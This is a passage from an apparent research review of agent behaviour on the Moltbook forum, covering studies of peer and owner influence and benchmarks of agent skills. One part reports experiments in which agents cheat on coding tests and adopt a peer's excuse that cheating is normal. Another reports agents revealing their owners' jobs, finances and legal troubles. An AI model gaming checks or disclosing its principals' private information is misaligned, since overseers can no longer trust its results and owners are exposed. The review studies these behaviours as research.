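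The two researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 2,000 comments. It classed 28% as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive. These percentages don't describe the whole forum, because the researchers chose the comments for their high, zero or negative overlap. But they help explain why the February study of tutorials, which sampled only five threads, found so many more real responses.

Agents stayed on topic more often when they replied to each other directly. Among replies to another comment, 27% shared no content words with that comment, while 56% of comments placed directly under a post shared none with the post. Shekkizhar and Earle point out that companies train language models for turn-by-turn conversation, which replying to a comment resembles more than commenting on a post does. Only 5% of the comments in their data were replies to other comments.

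Agents on Moltbook rarely joined the discussion under their own posts. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the site for 40 days, to March 9, and collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 91.4% of the threads with any comments, the author of the post never commented. On Reddit, authors take part in 30–40% of their own threads. An agent may read the comments on its tutorial and improve the skill without replying, but the agents that asked a question or suggested a change would not know that it had.

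Agents also did not help each other find the good comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments got no upvote, and that the comments received 1,084 downvotes in total. They attribute the lack of voting to the platform's instructions, which made commenting, but not voting, a step in each visit. An agent reading a long thread under a tutorial therefore has only the text to go on when judging which correction is right.

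The researchers also ran a program that classifies how one statement in an argument relates to another. It found no connection in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2% and disagreement in 0.01%. The share of support is sizeable, but support is also the easiest kind of comment to produce. The figure for disagreement is so low that the program may be missing some of it, since its developers trained it on human debates and language models often open an objection with praise.

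Few agents stayed long enough to build on one another's work. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the 40-day period ended.

### Half of the links lead to ClawHub

Moltbook was full of links to skills, as one would expect of a forum where agents exchange them. Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted, 48.4% went to ClawHub, while 290 links went to Wikipedia. On the face of it, this is the strongest sign in the data that agents were passing each other things they could use.

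Zerhoudi and colleagues think it more likely that the links were automated comment spam. Four fifths of all links on the forum were in comments, and 97% of those were in comments directly under a post. Their position is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all comments on Moltbook are directly under a post. The number of links is better evidence. There were 470,000 links to ClawHub, roughly 150 for each of its 3,000 or so skills, on a forum where most comments ignore the post they are under. The links came from many accounts, and the three most prolific posted under 4% of them. That would fit either many agents recommending skills they liked or many accounts running much the same promotion.

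We can't tell from link counts whether agents influence one another, because a link that no agent follows has no effect and even a spammed link may lead to an installation. Records of which skills agents installed after seeing a link would be far more useful.

An agent would also have had trouble finding help with a particular job. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities large enough to study contained nearly all of them in similar proportions. Agents in m/chess, for example, discussed other topics but not chess. Almost 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

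### Whether upvotes change agents

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) disagree that agents ignore each other. In *MoltNet*, they followed 148,335 agents on the forum to the end of February and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards, posting more after a success and drifting away from the character their owners gave them.

For the first claim, the researchers calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes had encouraged the agent. The share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma, Moltbook's reputation score, and fell steadily to about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking, which had only 5 karma.

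Chance can produce much of this pattern. If votes had no effect, an agent's most popular post would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its history. For an agent with n posts, the share that came after the most popular one would average (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for three posts, 45% for ten and nearly 50% for several hundred. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts each. The 60% at the top is too high to be explained this way. But agents that keep posting after their best post have more chances to collect karma, so they will tend to rank near the top by karma whether or not the votes encouraged them.

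To measure drift, Feng and colleagues used embeddings to compare each agent's posts with its profile description. They included 9,214 agents with at least three posts and a description of reasonable length. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents showed a decline.

That is a sizeable drop, but the votes may not have caused it. The same researchers found that agents' posts and comments matched their descriptions less well each day over their first week, whatever votes they got. Many newcomers begin by introducing themselves, and introductions naturally resemble profiles. The data also include a craze for minting tokens, in which agents posted short blocks of code to claim a cryptocurrency. These made up 57.2% of all posts, including more than 356,000 on February 9, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end. Joining in would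 have made an agent's posts less like almost any description. A fair test would split each agent's history at a random post rather than its most popular one and check whether similarity fell as much. Without that comparison, the drop shows only that agents changed over time.

Even taken at face value, these results are compatible with the zero that Li, Li and Zhou found, because the two teams measured different things. An agent with a cooking assistant's profile might win its most upvotes for a post about AI consciousness, then post twice as often, about football, token prices and the weather. The votes might have made it more active without teaching it what other agents valued. Feng and colleagues would record more activity and a drift from its persona, but Li, Li and Zhou would record no Net Progress, because the new posts are no closer to the popular post than to the unpopular ones.

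Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents notice what others do. Agents objected when the minting posts spread to communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Of 886 posts that discussed the minting in such communities, 305 were complaints. The complaints came from 51 communities, 30 of which had no minting posts of their own, so at least some agents were reacting to something they had seen elsewhere on the forum.

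### Communities that grow alike without imitation

Agents in the same community do tend to write alike. Feng and colleagues found recognizable types of post in 130 of the 189 larger submolts and concluded that agents converge on local norms. If agents picked up these habits from their neighbors, they might pick up working methods too.

But a community can also become more uniform because similar agents join it and dissimilar ones leave. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 100 days of data ending on May 6. In 31 of the 42 submolts they studied, posts became more alike over time relative to the forum-wide trend. This convergence was clearest in small, specialised communities and did not occur in m/todayilearned.

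The researchers then looked only at agents that had been active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks, since these had the most time to adapt to their community. They did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the community they had chosen than to another picked at random, with average similarities of 0.47 and 0.34. Agents whose posts were typical of their community stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

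Topic explains some of the newcomers' head start, since an agent that joins a community about a digital currency will probably write about that currency. But Li, Han and colleagues extend the null result on text well beyond the forum's chaotic first two weeks, and they show how a community can seem to have taught its members something they already knew before they joined. The same could happen with skills. If most agents in a community use a certain script, the community may have spread it, or the script may be why they joined.

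In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) offer evidence that agents do influence one another. They traced 10,323 "cascades" among 90,704 agents up to February 20, and classed 317 of them as being about skills. The more often an agent had been exposed to a phrase, the more likely it was to use it, though further exposure eventually added little. Agents that pick up words from each other would produce this pattern.

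Yee and Koh define a cascade as any phrase of two to five words that appears in posts by at least two agents. They treat the first agent to use it as the source and the others as adopters. But many agents run on the same few models and write about the same events, so two of them can easily arrive at a phrase like "context window" independently. In the second statistical model, which estimates how soon an agent adopts a phrase, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which also fits poorly with the idea that phrases spread between agents. Yee and Koh acknowledge that their method would miss an agent that took up a practice without the wording.

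They also looked for agents solving problems together. Among 60,045 technical threads, they found only 164 in which at least three agents kept up a discussion for half an hour or more. These threads scored lower than similar threads with a single agent, on a scale that rewards working code and tests. Harder problems may draw in more agents, so the comparison doesn't show that working together made the agents perform worse.

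### The same kinds of model are easy to sway in a laboratory

Language models can strongly influence one another's answers. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models judge whether texts were sarcastic and whether they were positive or negative, and answer yes-or-no common-sense questions. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one the other's answer and explanation and asked it to reconsider. They scored the influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete reversal), and most pairs scored above 0.5. Even a confident model could be swayed. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer ten times out of ten for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet a dissenting peer moved it by an average of 0.89.

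The setting differs from Moltbook's in ways that could explain why agents there seem so unmoved. Laustsen and colleagues showed the model one peer's argument, told it to reconsider and recorded its next answer. An agent on Moltbook gets a batch of posts and isn't asked to reconsider anything, and Li, Li and Zhou looked for the effect across its next 20 posts. A model that changes its answer in a laboratory also hasn't necessarily learned anything. It may drop the new view once the peer's message is gone, and a model this easy to persuade will accept bad arguments as well as good ones.

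Evidence from the forum suggests that agents do react to what they read. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that about 30% of replies to negative posts and comments were also negative, compared with about 20% of comments overall. But they found little sign that a negative mood carried over to the next day. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among groups of agents, describes agents that saw others disclose personal information and then volunteered family details nobody had asked for. It concludes that a norm can influence agents without their internalising it, as long as the example is in their context.

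If so, it matters whether agents retain anything after the context is gone, and researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have memory. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the features that set the forum apart from earlier agent societies, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that its agents have no persistent memory across sessions. The latter claim is too strong for OpenClaw agents, whose memory files can pick up forum posts, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* warned. The null result may therefore include both agents that saved a lesson but did not use it in their posts and agents that never saved one.

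### What an agent's posts can't show

Suppose an agent reads the podcast tutorial, installs the skill and starts turning its owner's newsletter into audio every day. Its character file gives it an interest in philosophy, so it keeps posting about that. Its drift is small, its Net Progress is zero, and its posts are no closer to the tutorial than before. By every measure in Li, Li and Zhou's study, the tutorial has had no influence on the agent, although the agent can now do something it couldn't do before. The measures could also show influence where an agent has gained no skill, for example if it wrote about podcasts for a month after reading the tutorial but still couldn't make one.

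Embeddings also detect changes of topic better than changes of opinion. A post that recommends deleting old memory notes and a post that warns against it will usually have similar embeddings because they share a topic. If one agent persuaded another to switch between these positions, the embeddings of the second agent's posts might barely change.

The null result counts most strongly against the idea that conversation on Moltbook changes what agents care about and discuss. Any such change should appear in their posts, and researchers have looked for it in several ways over periods of up to 100 days. The result is much weaker evidence against the idea that agents pick up tools without posting or commenting, because an agent can find a skill just by reading, and the comment test leaves out agents that only read.

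The time covered also matters, because Li, Li and Zhou had less than two weeks of data. The busiest accounts can write 20 posts in a few hours, so a new way of phrasing things could appear within two weeks. But an agent that found a good skill for tax returns in the first week of February might not have opened it until April.

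## The case that owners and platform instructions shape agents more than peers do

An agent that ignores other agents' posts may get its interests and habits from its owner, who writes its character file and gives it work, or from Moltbook, which supplies the checklist it follows on each visit.

### What an owner can change with one file

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the owner's influence directly by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of the agents differed from a default agent only in SOUL.md, the character file. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment, compared with 261 for an agent with an explainer's character and nine for one told to speak rarely but with certainty. An agent with an argumentative character used phrases of disagreement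 about three times as often as the default.

Another four agents differed from the default only in their model. Their average length ranged from 96 words with GPT 5.4 to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7, a much narrower range than SOUL.md produced.

Wilson and colleagues ran only one agent per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also chose extreme characters, and the message that started each session reminded these agents to follow SOUL.md. They did not let agents edit their own SOUL.md, which removed one way a persuasive post could have a lasting effect. The experiment shows that an owner can change an agent a great deal, but many owners may not try. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, suggests that some owners direct their agents precisely while others give them a lot of freedom.

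### How closely agents resemble their owners

In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for owners' influence on their agents among ordinary users. Moltbook publicly links agents to their owners' Twitter accounts, so the researchers could compare what 10,659 agents posted in the forum's first week with up to ten recent tweets by each owner. They left out the standard tweets owners post to claim their agents.

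The researchers measured 43 features of the writing, covering topics, values, emotional tone and style. For each feature, they ranked the owners and the agents separately and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Of the 43 correlations, 37 were significant after correction for the number of tests.

The strongest relationship was for the use of capital letters, at 0.174. Talk of cryptocurrency came next at 0.166, followed by negative wording at 0.153. Values carried over less. The five measures of moral vocabulary ranged from 0.023 to 0.054, and political leaning, as rated by a language model, reached 0.061. Expressions of joy and hashtags showed no relationship. The median for all 43 features was 0.067.

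These correlations are weak. Based on the squared correlations, owners' ranks account for about 3% of the variation in agents' ranks for capital letters and under half a percent for the median feature. With more than 10,000 pairs, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant.

The true resemblance is probably somewhat stronger, because the median agent had written only two posts and no owner contributed more than ten tweets. Luo and colleagues also say that one person's style is only consistent at about 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms. But the paper they cite for this benchmark is about how characters in film dialogue adapt to each other's style, so it is a poor guide here.

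The resemblance is weak, but it is specific to each agent's owner. When the researchers paired agents with owners at random, all 37 correlations were lower than for the real pairs. They also used embeddings to compare the texts as a whole, and the average similarity was 0.288 for real pairs and 0.205 for random ones.

Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared owners' Twitter bios with their agents' Moltbook bios and found that only 1.9% of the distinct words in the two bios appeared in both. Owners used words like "founder" and "crypto", while agents described themselves as helpful AI assistants. The researchers concluded that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity.

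The two results are compatible because word overlap measures whether an owner and agent sound alike, whereas Luo and colleagues measured whether differences between owners reappear as differences between their agents. A crypto founder's agent may introduce itself as a helpful assistant and still post about crypto more than most agents do. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, agents averaged 0.447 and owners 0.129, so agents were much more cheerful than their owners. Yet less cheerful owners tended to have less cheerful agents.

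### Whether the resemblance comes from everyday use

Luo and colleagues think agents pick up these traits through everyday use. An agent sees its owner's messages and documents and gets feedback on its drafts, and some of this stays in its context or its memory files. The researchers could not see those files or conversations, so they reached this explanation by arguing against the alternatives.

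The main alternative explanation is that owners configure their agents to be like them. About half the agents had no public bio, and among those agents 33 of the 37 correlations were still significant and about as strong as in the full sample. But the agent writes the bio when it registers, so an agent without one may still have a detailed SOUL.md. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run into March, found bios on 94% of profiles, so some agents without bios in the first week may just not have written them yet.

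The researchers also found that agent-owner pairs that were alike in one group of features tended to be alike in the others. For example, the correlation between resemblance in affect and resemblance in style was 0.224. Setting only an agent's topics would not produce this pattern. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a single SOUL.md can set an agent's topics, values and tone together. If an owner wrote the agent's posts, the two would also be alike in every group of features.

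Language may also explain part of the pattern. Before counting words, the researchers removed all characters outside the basic Latin set, which deletes nearly all of a Chinese text. An owner and agent who both write in Chinese would score close to zero on topics, moral vocabulary and pronouns, and so would look alike. The agent did get its language from its owner, but this is much less interesting than picking up the owner's values.

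The direction of influence is also less certain than the paper suggests. According to its introduction, the owners' tweets all predate their agents, which would rule out agents influencing their owners. But the data section describes collecting each owner's latest tweets as of February 7, whether or not they predated the agent. An owner who had spent that week tweeting about their agent's posts would resemble the agent for that reason.

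A better test of the everyday-use explanation would be whether agents grow more like their owners the longer they work for them, but that would take much more than a week of posts. OpenClaw was only about two months old, so even the earliest users had had little time to shape an agent through daily work. Luo and colleagues describe their conclusion as one of "consistency, not proof".

### What agents reveal about their owners

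An agent that knows its owner well can also reveal personal information about them. Luo and colleagues had Claude Haiku check all 44,588 posts by these agents for such information, excluding any kind already in the agent's public bio. In the posts the model flagged with high confidence, 3,685 agents (34.6%) had disclosed something. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these flags and found that 12% were wrong.

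Most disclosures concerned the owner's work. About 27% of agents revealed something about the owner's job, 4% something about their finances and 1% something about their health. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. It is unclear how many disclosures were against the owner's wishes, and agents may have invented some details. The likelihood that an agent disclosed something rose by 1.3 percentage points with each standard deviation of resemblance to its owner.

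Skill-sharing makes such disclosures hard to avoid, because explaining why a skill is useful usually means describing the owner's work. The podcast tutorial, for instance, reveals that the agent's owner is a family physician. Moltbook also encouraged such posts by suggesting in its skill file that agents "share something you helped your human with today", as Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

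The same file may explain why so many agents call their owner "my human". Every new agent read these instructions, which already used the expression, so agents could have learned it there rather than from one another. Li found it in about 17% of what agents wrote before the site's shutdown at the end of January.

### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files that agents fetch on each visit, dated between January 30 and March 5, and identified six changes to the files. They treated each change as a natural experiment and compared the forum in the week before with the week after, or with the four days after for the last change.

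| Date (2026) | Change | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with at least one comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
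| February 25 | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About March 1 | Checklist rewritten | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

The limits on new agents allowed three posts, 20 comments and one new community. They appear to have had the largest effect, an 88% drop in first-day activity. Almost all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to fewer than one. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts, which was above the limit and only slightly fewer than before.

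A limit of 20 comments could have this effect if a few accounts had been posting hundreds each, but the newcomers had also changed. The week before included the February 5 flood of spam comments, and the week after included the token-minting craze, when many accounts posted but hardly commented. The 88% therefore reflects both the limits and a different kind of newcomer.

The 83% fall in crypto posts is even less convincing, because most of it was part of a general decline in activity. Crypto's share of m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period. The rule may have worked more slowly, since crypto's share was down to 15% in the week before February 25, but that share rebounded to 53% after the next change.

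That change combined the puzzle, which should have made posting harder, with looser rules on following, which may have given agents more reason to post. The number of posts more than doubled, but the data cannot show how much either measure contributed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and the steps in their checklist but ignore general advice. Their main example is voting. Moltbook's skill file had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, with little result, and the rewritten checklist instructed them to do it. The share of comments with an upvote then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly.

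The new checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority. In the next four days of data, agents took part in 12.7% of the threads on their own posts, compared with 13.1% before. Evidently, agents don't always do what the checklist says, at least not at once.

Posts halved in March, which is better evidence that agents follow written instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to a new line telling agents not to post just because it had been a while. The line was advice rather than a limit, and agents seem to have followed it. But the whole checklist changed at the same time, so another part of it may have caused the drop.

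These experiments leave little doubt that Moltbook can change what agents do on the forum. But how often an agent posts is not a skill, and none of the six changes concerned how well agents worked for their owners.

### How many posts people steer or write

Owners can also shape the forum more directly, by telling an agent what to post or by writing the post themselves. Chen and colleagues used posting patterns and disclosures in agents' profiles to estimate that people steered 15–20% of active posters.

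Li's estimate is much higher. He reasoned that an agent running on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, and that prompts from a person would make the intervals less regular. For each agent, he divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents had too few posts to classify.

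Although regular posting is good evidence that an agent runs on a timer, irregular posting doesn't reliably show that a person is prompting it. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, points out that an agent may respond to a mention, retry after an error, or stop because its owner has closed the laptop. It may also check the forum and decide not to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of the data. One of these typically acted again within about a hundredth of a second, too fast for a person.

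Events on the forum would also have made regular agents look irregular. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during Li's two weeks of data. An agent with 21 posts that posted every four hours except during the shutdown would score about 1.5 if the gap counted as one of its intervals, well into the human-influenced range. Two days after the site returned, Moltbook changed the interval between visits to 30 minutes, which could have disrupted posting rhythms again.

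Li's main support for his method comes from the same shutdown. Owners had to log their agents back in afterwards, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But logging an agent back in quickly shows only that its owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote its posts. Li also gives a conflicting account, in which the agents with regular timing needed no help and resumed before people returned to the others. He acknowledges that he had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

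Luo and colleagues faced the same problem, because an agent whose owner wrote its posts would resemble that owner. They removed agents that looked human-controlled, using one filter that caught 8.8% of all agents and another that caught 20.1%. Of their 37 significant correlations, 36 survived the first filter and 32 the second. This is reassuring, but both filters rely on timing, which is weak evidence for an agent with two posts. The researchers also relied on the platform's documentation for the claim that people could not post directly, but Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent.

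The true share of human-steered agents is therefore unknown, though it may matter less for skill-sharing than it seems. If the physician told his agent to write up the podcast skill, the post would count as human-influenced, but the skill would work as well for another agent. If he wrote the tutorial himself, an agent that used it would be learning from a person rather than a peer, but the post would look the same to that agent.

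### What owners learn from their agents

Agents can also influence their owners. In their study of several forums, Chen and colleagues argue that people learn by configuring their agents, a process they call "bidirectional scaffolding". The idea comes from research on teachable agents, which are computer characters that students teach. Students learn the material better because they have to explain it.

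The paper's best example is a discussion about when an agent should wake its owner. The participants settled on a rule that anything involving money, safety or an irreversible step justified waking the owner, while everything else could wait until morning. According to the paper, owners reported that writing down such rules made them rethink their priorities and routines.

The evidence for this is anecdotal and includes a few social media posts, one of them by an engineer who found that explaining a project to an AI made him spell out decisions he had never put into words. The paper does not measure how often this happens or whether owners work better as a result.

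But if owners do learn this way, their influence is harder to separate from that of peers. An owner who reads the discussion about waking people may copy the rule into their own agent's files. The agent would then behave differently because of what other agents wrote, even if it never read the discussion, but to an outside observer the change would look like the owner's influence.

### The comparison no one has made

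None of these studies compares the influence of owners and peers on the same agents and the same outcome. Luo and colleagues' weak correlations and the null results on peer influence don't together show that owners matter more, because the correlations concern differences between agents, while the null results concern changes within an agent over time. An agent could get its character from its owner and still learn a useful technique from a peer.

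*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment, though it did not take place on a forum. The researchers gave 1,260 agents coding tasks they could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. The agents worked in teams of three and shared a chat with a fourth member, which the researchers controlled. In some teams, this member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent.

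When the fourth member was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The share rose to 66.2% when that member admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% when it reported the problem honestly. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the messages must have caused the difference. Agents that cheated also picked up the cheater's excuse. Of those that had read its message, 13.7% claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate.

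But the choice of model mattered far more. In an earlier study by the same team with the same seven models, two never cheated and one always did. In the new experiment, the peer's message affected only the models that were not already consistently cheating or consistently refraining. Owners normally choose their assistant agent's model, so this is some evidence that they influence agents more than peers do. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not vary the instructions an owner would write, apart from telling half the teams that an auditor would read the chat. They also measured what agents did during the task, when the peer's message could still be in their context.

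A direct comparison would combine this design with that of Wilson and colleagues. Researchers would give some agents a SOUL.md that recommends one method for a job, show some of those agents a peer's post that recommends another, and see which method each agent uses in a later session.

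## Whether a skill written by someone else makes an agent better at its tasks

Moltbook could be useful to agents even if their conversations there have no effect on them. The forum has many links to ClawHub, and an agent that follows one and installs a good skill may do its owner's work better.

Researchers have tested many times since February 2026 how much a good skill helps an agent. They have much less evidence on whether the skills that agents share are good, and sharing skills on a forum only helps agents if they are.

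### The same task with and without a skill

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents succeeded at the same tasks with and without skills. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the data files and starts in the same state every time. In one condition, the container also has a folder of curated skills, which people wrote or selected with care. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them and decide to open them, as an OpenClaw agent would. When the agent finishes, a program runs a fixed set of tests on its output, and the attempt passes only if every test succeeds.

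The latest version has 87 tasks, in fields such as finance, natural science, office work and software engineering. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent, and gave each one three attempts at every task with skills and three without. The average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 25.7 for GLM 5.1, an open model. With skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of the time, which was higher than the best result without skills, GPT-5.5's 51.5%.

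The skills have remained useful so far as models have improved. In the first version, from February, older models passed only 24.3% of the time without the skills and gained an average of 16.2 points with them, though some of the tasks were different.

How much skills help also depends on the software that runs the model. With the skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. The test did not include OpenClaw.

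### What one skill supplied

In one task, the agent gets river-flow data from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding. This requires estimating from past flows how rarely a flow of a given size occurs. Without a skill, agents typically applied a simple threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed one attempt in 54 (1.9%).

The skill gives the name of the distribution the USGS uses for this purpose, Log-Pearson Type III. It also gives the exact function calls in SciPy, a scientific computing library, and explains how to interpret the parameters. With the skill, agents passed 37 of 54 attempts (68.5%).

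This distribution almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, and the models are good at writing code. They seem to have lacked the knowledge that this job called for it. A professional convention like this fits in a few lines, so one agent could easily pass it to another.

Another task was to compare hedge funds' holdings using their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No agent completed it without a skill. The pass rate rose to 68.5% when agents had a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with another.

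In both cases the skill also led the agent to use the method the tests required. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that improved most and found that some of the skills specified the exact file format or rule that the tests checked. They prohibited skills from containing answers or details of a particular task, and they screened submissions for both. Even so, an owner who wants the job done by a different convention would benefit less from the same skill.

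### Why the average gain is probably too high

The researchers accepted 87 of 400 proposed tasks. One of their criteria was that a task should be much easier with skills than without, and they rejected tasks that agents could solve with no guidance. This selection made a large average gain almost certain. The figure of 16.6 points is a fair estimate of how much a good skill helps when an agent needs help, but owners also give their agents many jobs they can do without it.

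The skills in the benchmark were also unusually well written. Li and colleagues scored public skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and chose the benchmark's skills from the top quarter. These averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general, so the researchers describe their results as an optimistic scenario. The rubric measures how well a skill is written, not whether it works, so these scores can't be used to work out how much an average public skill would help.

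Agents did worse on a few tasks when they had skills. The researchers suggest that some skills lead agents to use more complicated methods than the task needs, or tools they can't debug. That may be right, but the largest losses they discuss are 7.4 percentage points, or four attempts out of 54, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

The early evidence against long skills has also weakened. In February, agents scored 2.9 points lower with skills than without them on the tasks with the longest skill files, and the researchers advised skill writers to keep skills short. In the latest version, skills raise scores on these tasks by 0.7 points. That is still far below the gains of 14.5 to 21.5 points on tasks with shorter files, but the longest group has only five tasks, which may be unusual in other ways.

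*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested presentation more fairly by keeping the content the same. It put the same knowledge either in one long file or in a short file that points to several others, and ran 82 SkillsBench tasks five times with each version. Agents opened more than three times as many of the skill's files with the divided version, but passed only 17 more attempts out of 410. How a skill is arranged therefore seems to matter much less than its content.

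### Skills that models write before trying the task

Agents on Moltbook often share skills written at least partly by a model. If models can't write useful skills, agents will gain little from sharing them there, even if curated skills work well.

The first results came in February, when Li and colleagues asked agents to write down the procedures they would need before starting each task. These self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points, and the researchers concluded that models cannot reliably write instructions that help them. *SoK*, a survey of research on skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), repeated the finding and attributed it to skills that contained wrong or overly specific rules.

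In the latest version of SkillsBench, one session writes the skill using a guide to skill-writing from Anthropic, and a new session gets only the finished skill and the task. The results were worse than before. Compared with using no skill, pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, bad advice doesn't seem to be the main reason. The researchers read a small number of logs from tasks where the conditions differed most. In 10 of the 12 they examined from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent never opened the skill or mentioned it. Claude sometimes used up its attempt writing the skill. On one task, Claude produced a correct answer during the skill-writing session but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

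That makes the size of the drop puzzling, since a skill the agent never opens should not change the result. Some other difference between the two sets of runs may be partly responsible. For example, eight of Gemini's 261 planned attempts had no result, which could account for up to three points of the drop if the researchers scored them as failures.

The logs include at least one skill that misled the agent. The task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan, and the self-generated skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters. Agents that used it were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept answers based on millimeters, so even this example is not clear-cut.

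These experiments also differ from the case of the podcast skill. The physician's agent built that skill with its owner, who could listen to the result and say what was wrong with it, rather than writing down in advance how it imagined such a job might go.

### Skills that models test and revise

Models write much better skills when they can try them out. In *Skill∞* (October 2026), Tao, Wu and colleagues had an agent test and revise skills automatically, then compared the resulting skills with other kinds on 83 SkillsBench tasks. They used GPT-6 Luna throughout.

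| Skill given to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated before the task | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's guide | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method with two rounds of revision | 54.5% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The process starts with a skill that contains only generic advice. An optimizing agent has a task agent, which runs on the same model, attempt a training task with the current skill, then reads the log to find out what went wrong. It writes one or two revised versions of the skill and records what it changed in each, what the change should achieve and what result would prove that expectation wrong. It then tests the new versions and passes them to a separate reviewer, which can't see the optimizing agent's reasoning. The reviewer rejects any version that changes nothing of substance or that the task agent never opened.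 The optimizing agent then picks the version to continue from, or stops. It can create up to four revised versions of each skill.

In one task, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the generic skill, it failed all five test attempts. The log of a training run showed that all 60 individual parts were correct, but a file combining several of them was not. The optimizing agent found that this happened because the export left out parts inside nested groups and recorded positions relative to each group instead of the whole scene. It added a script that handled both correctly, and the task agent then passed all five attempts.

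The instructions for the optimizing agent are themselves a skill, so Tao and colleagues also had it revise those. The original instructions made it too easy to accept a new version of a skill that scored no better than the old one. One revision allows this only if the log shows progress on the problem the change was meant to fix. Tao and colleagues call this process recursive self-improvement, although the model itself stays the same. Revising the instructions made a real difference, since with the original ones the optimized skills reached 55.9%, about the same as the curated skills.

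Skill∞'s lead over curated skills depends heavily on five mathematics tasks, where the pass rate was 92% with Skill∞ and 40% with curated skills. Without these tasks, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about 1.3. Curated skills were ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, where specialist knowledge probably matters more. On tasks that the agent could not do on its own but passed at least 40% of the time with a curated skill, its pass rate with Skill∞ was only 29.2%. The people who wrote the curated skills evidently knew things that the agent did not discover by trial and error.

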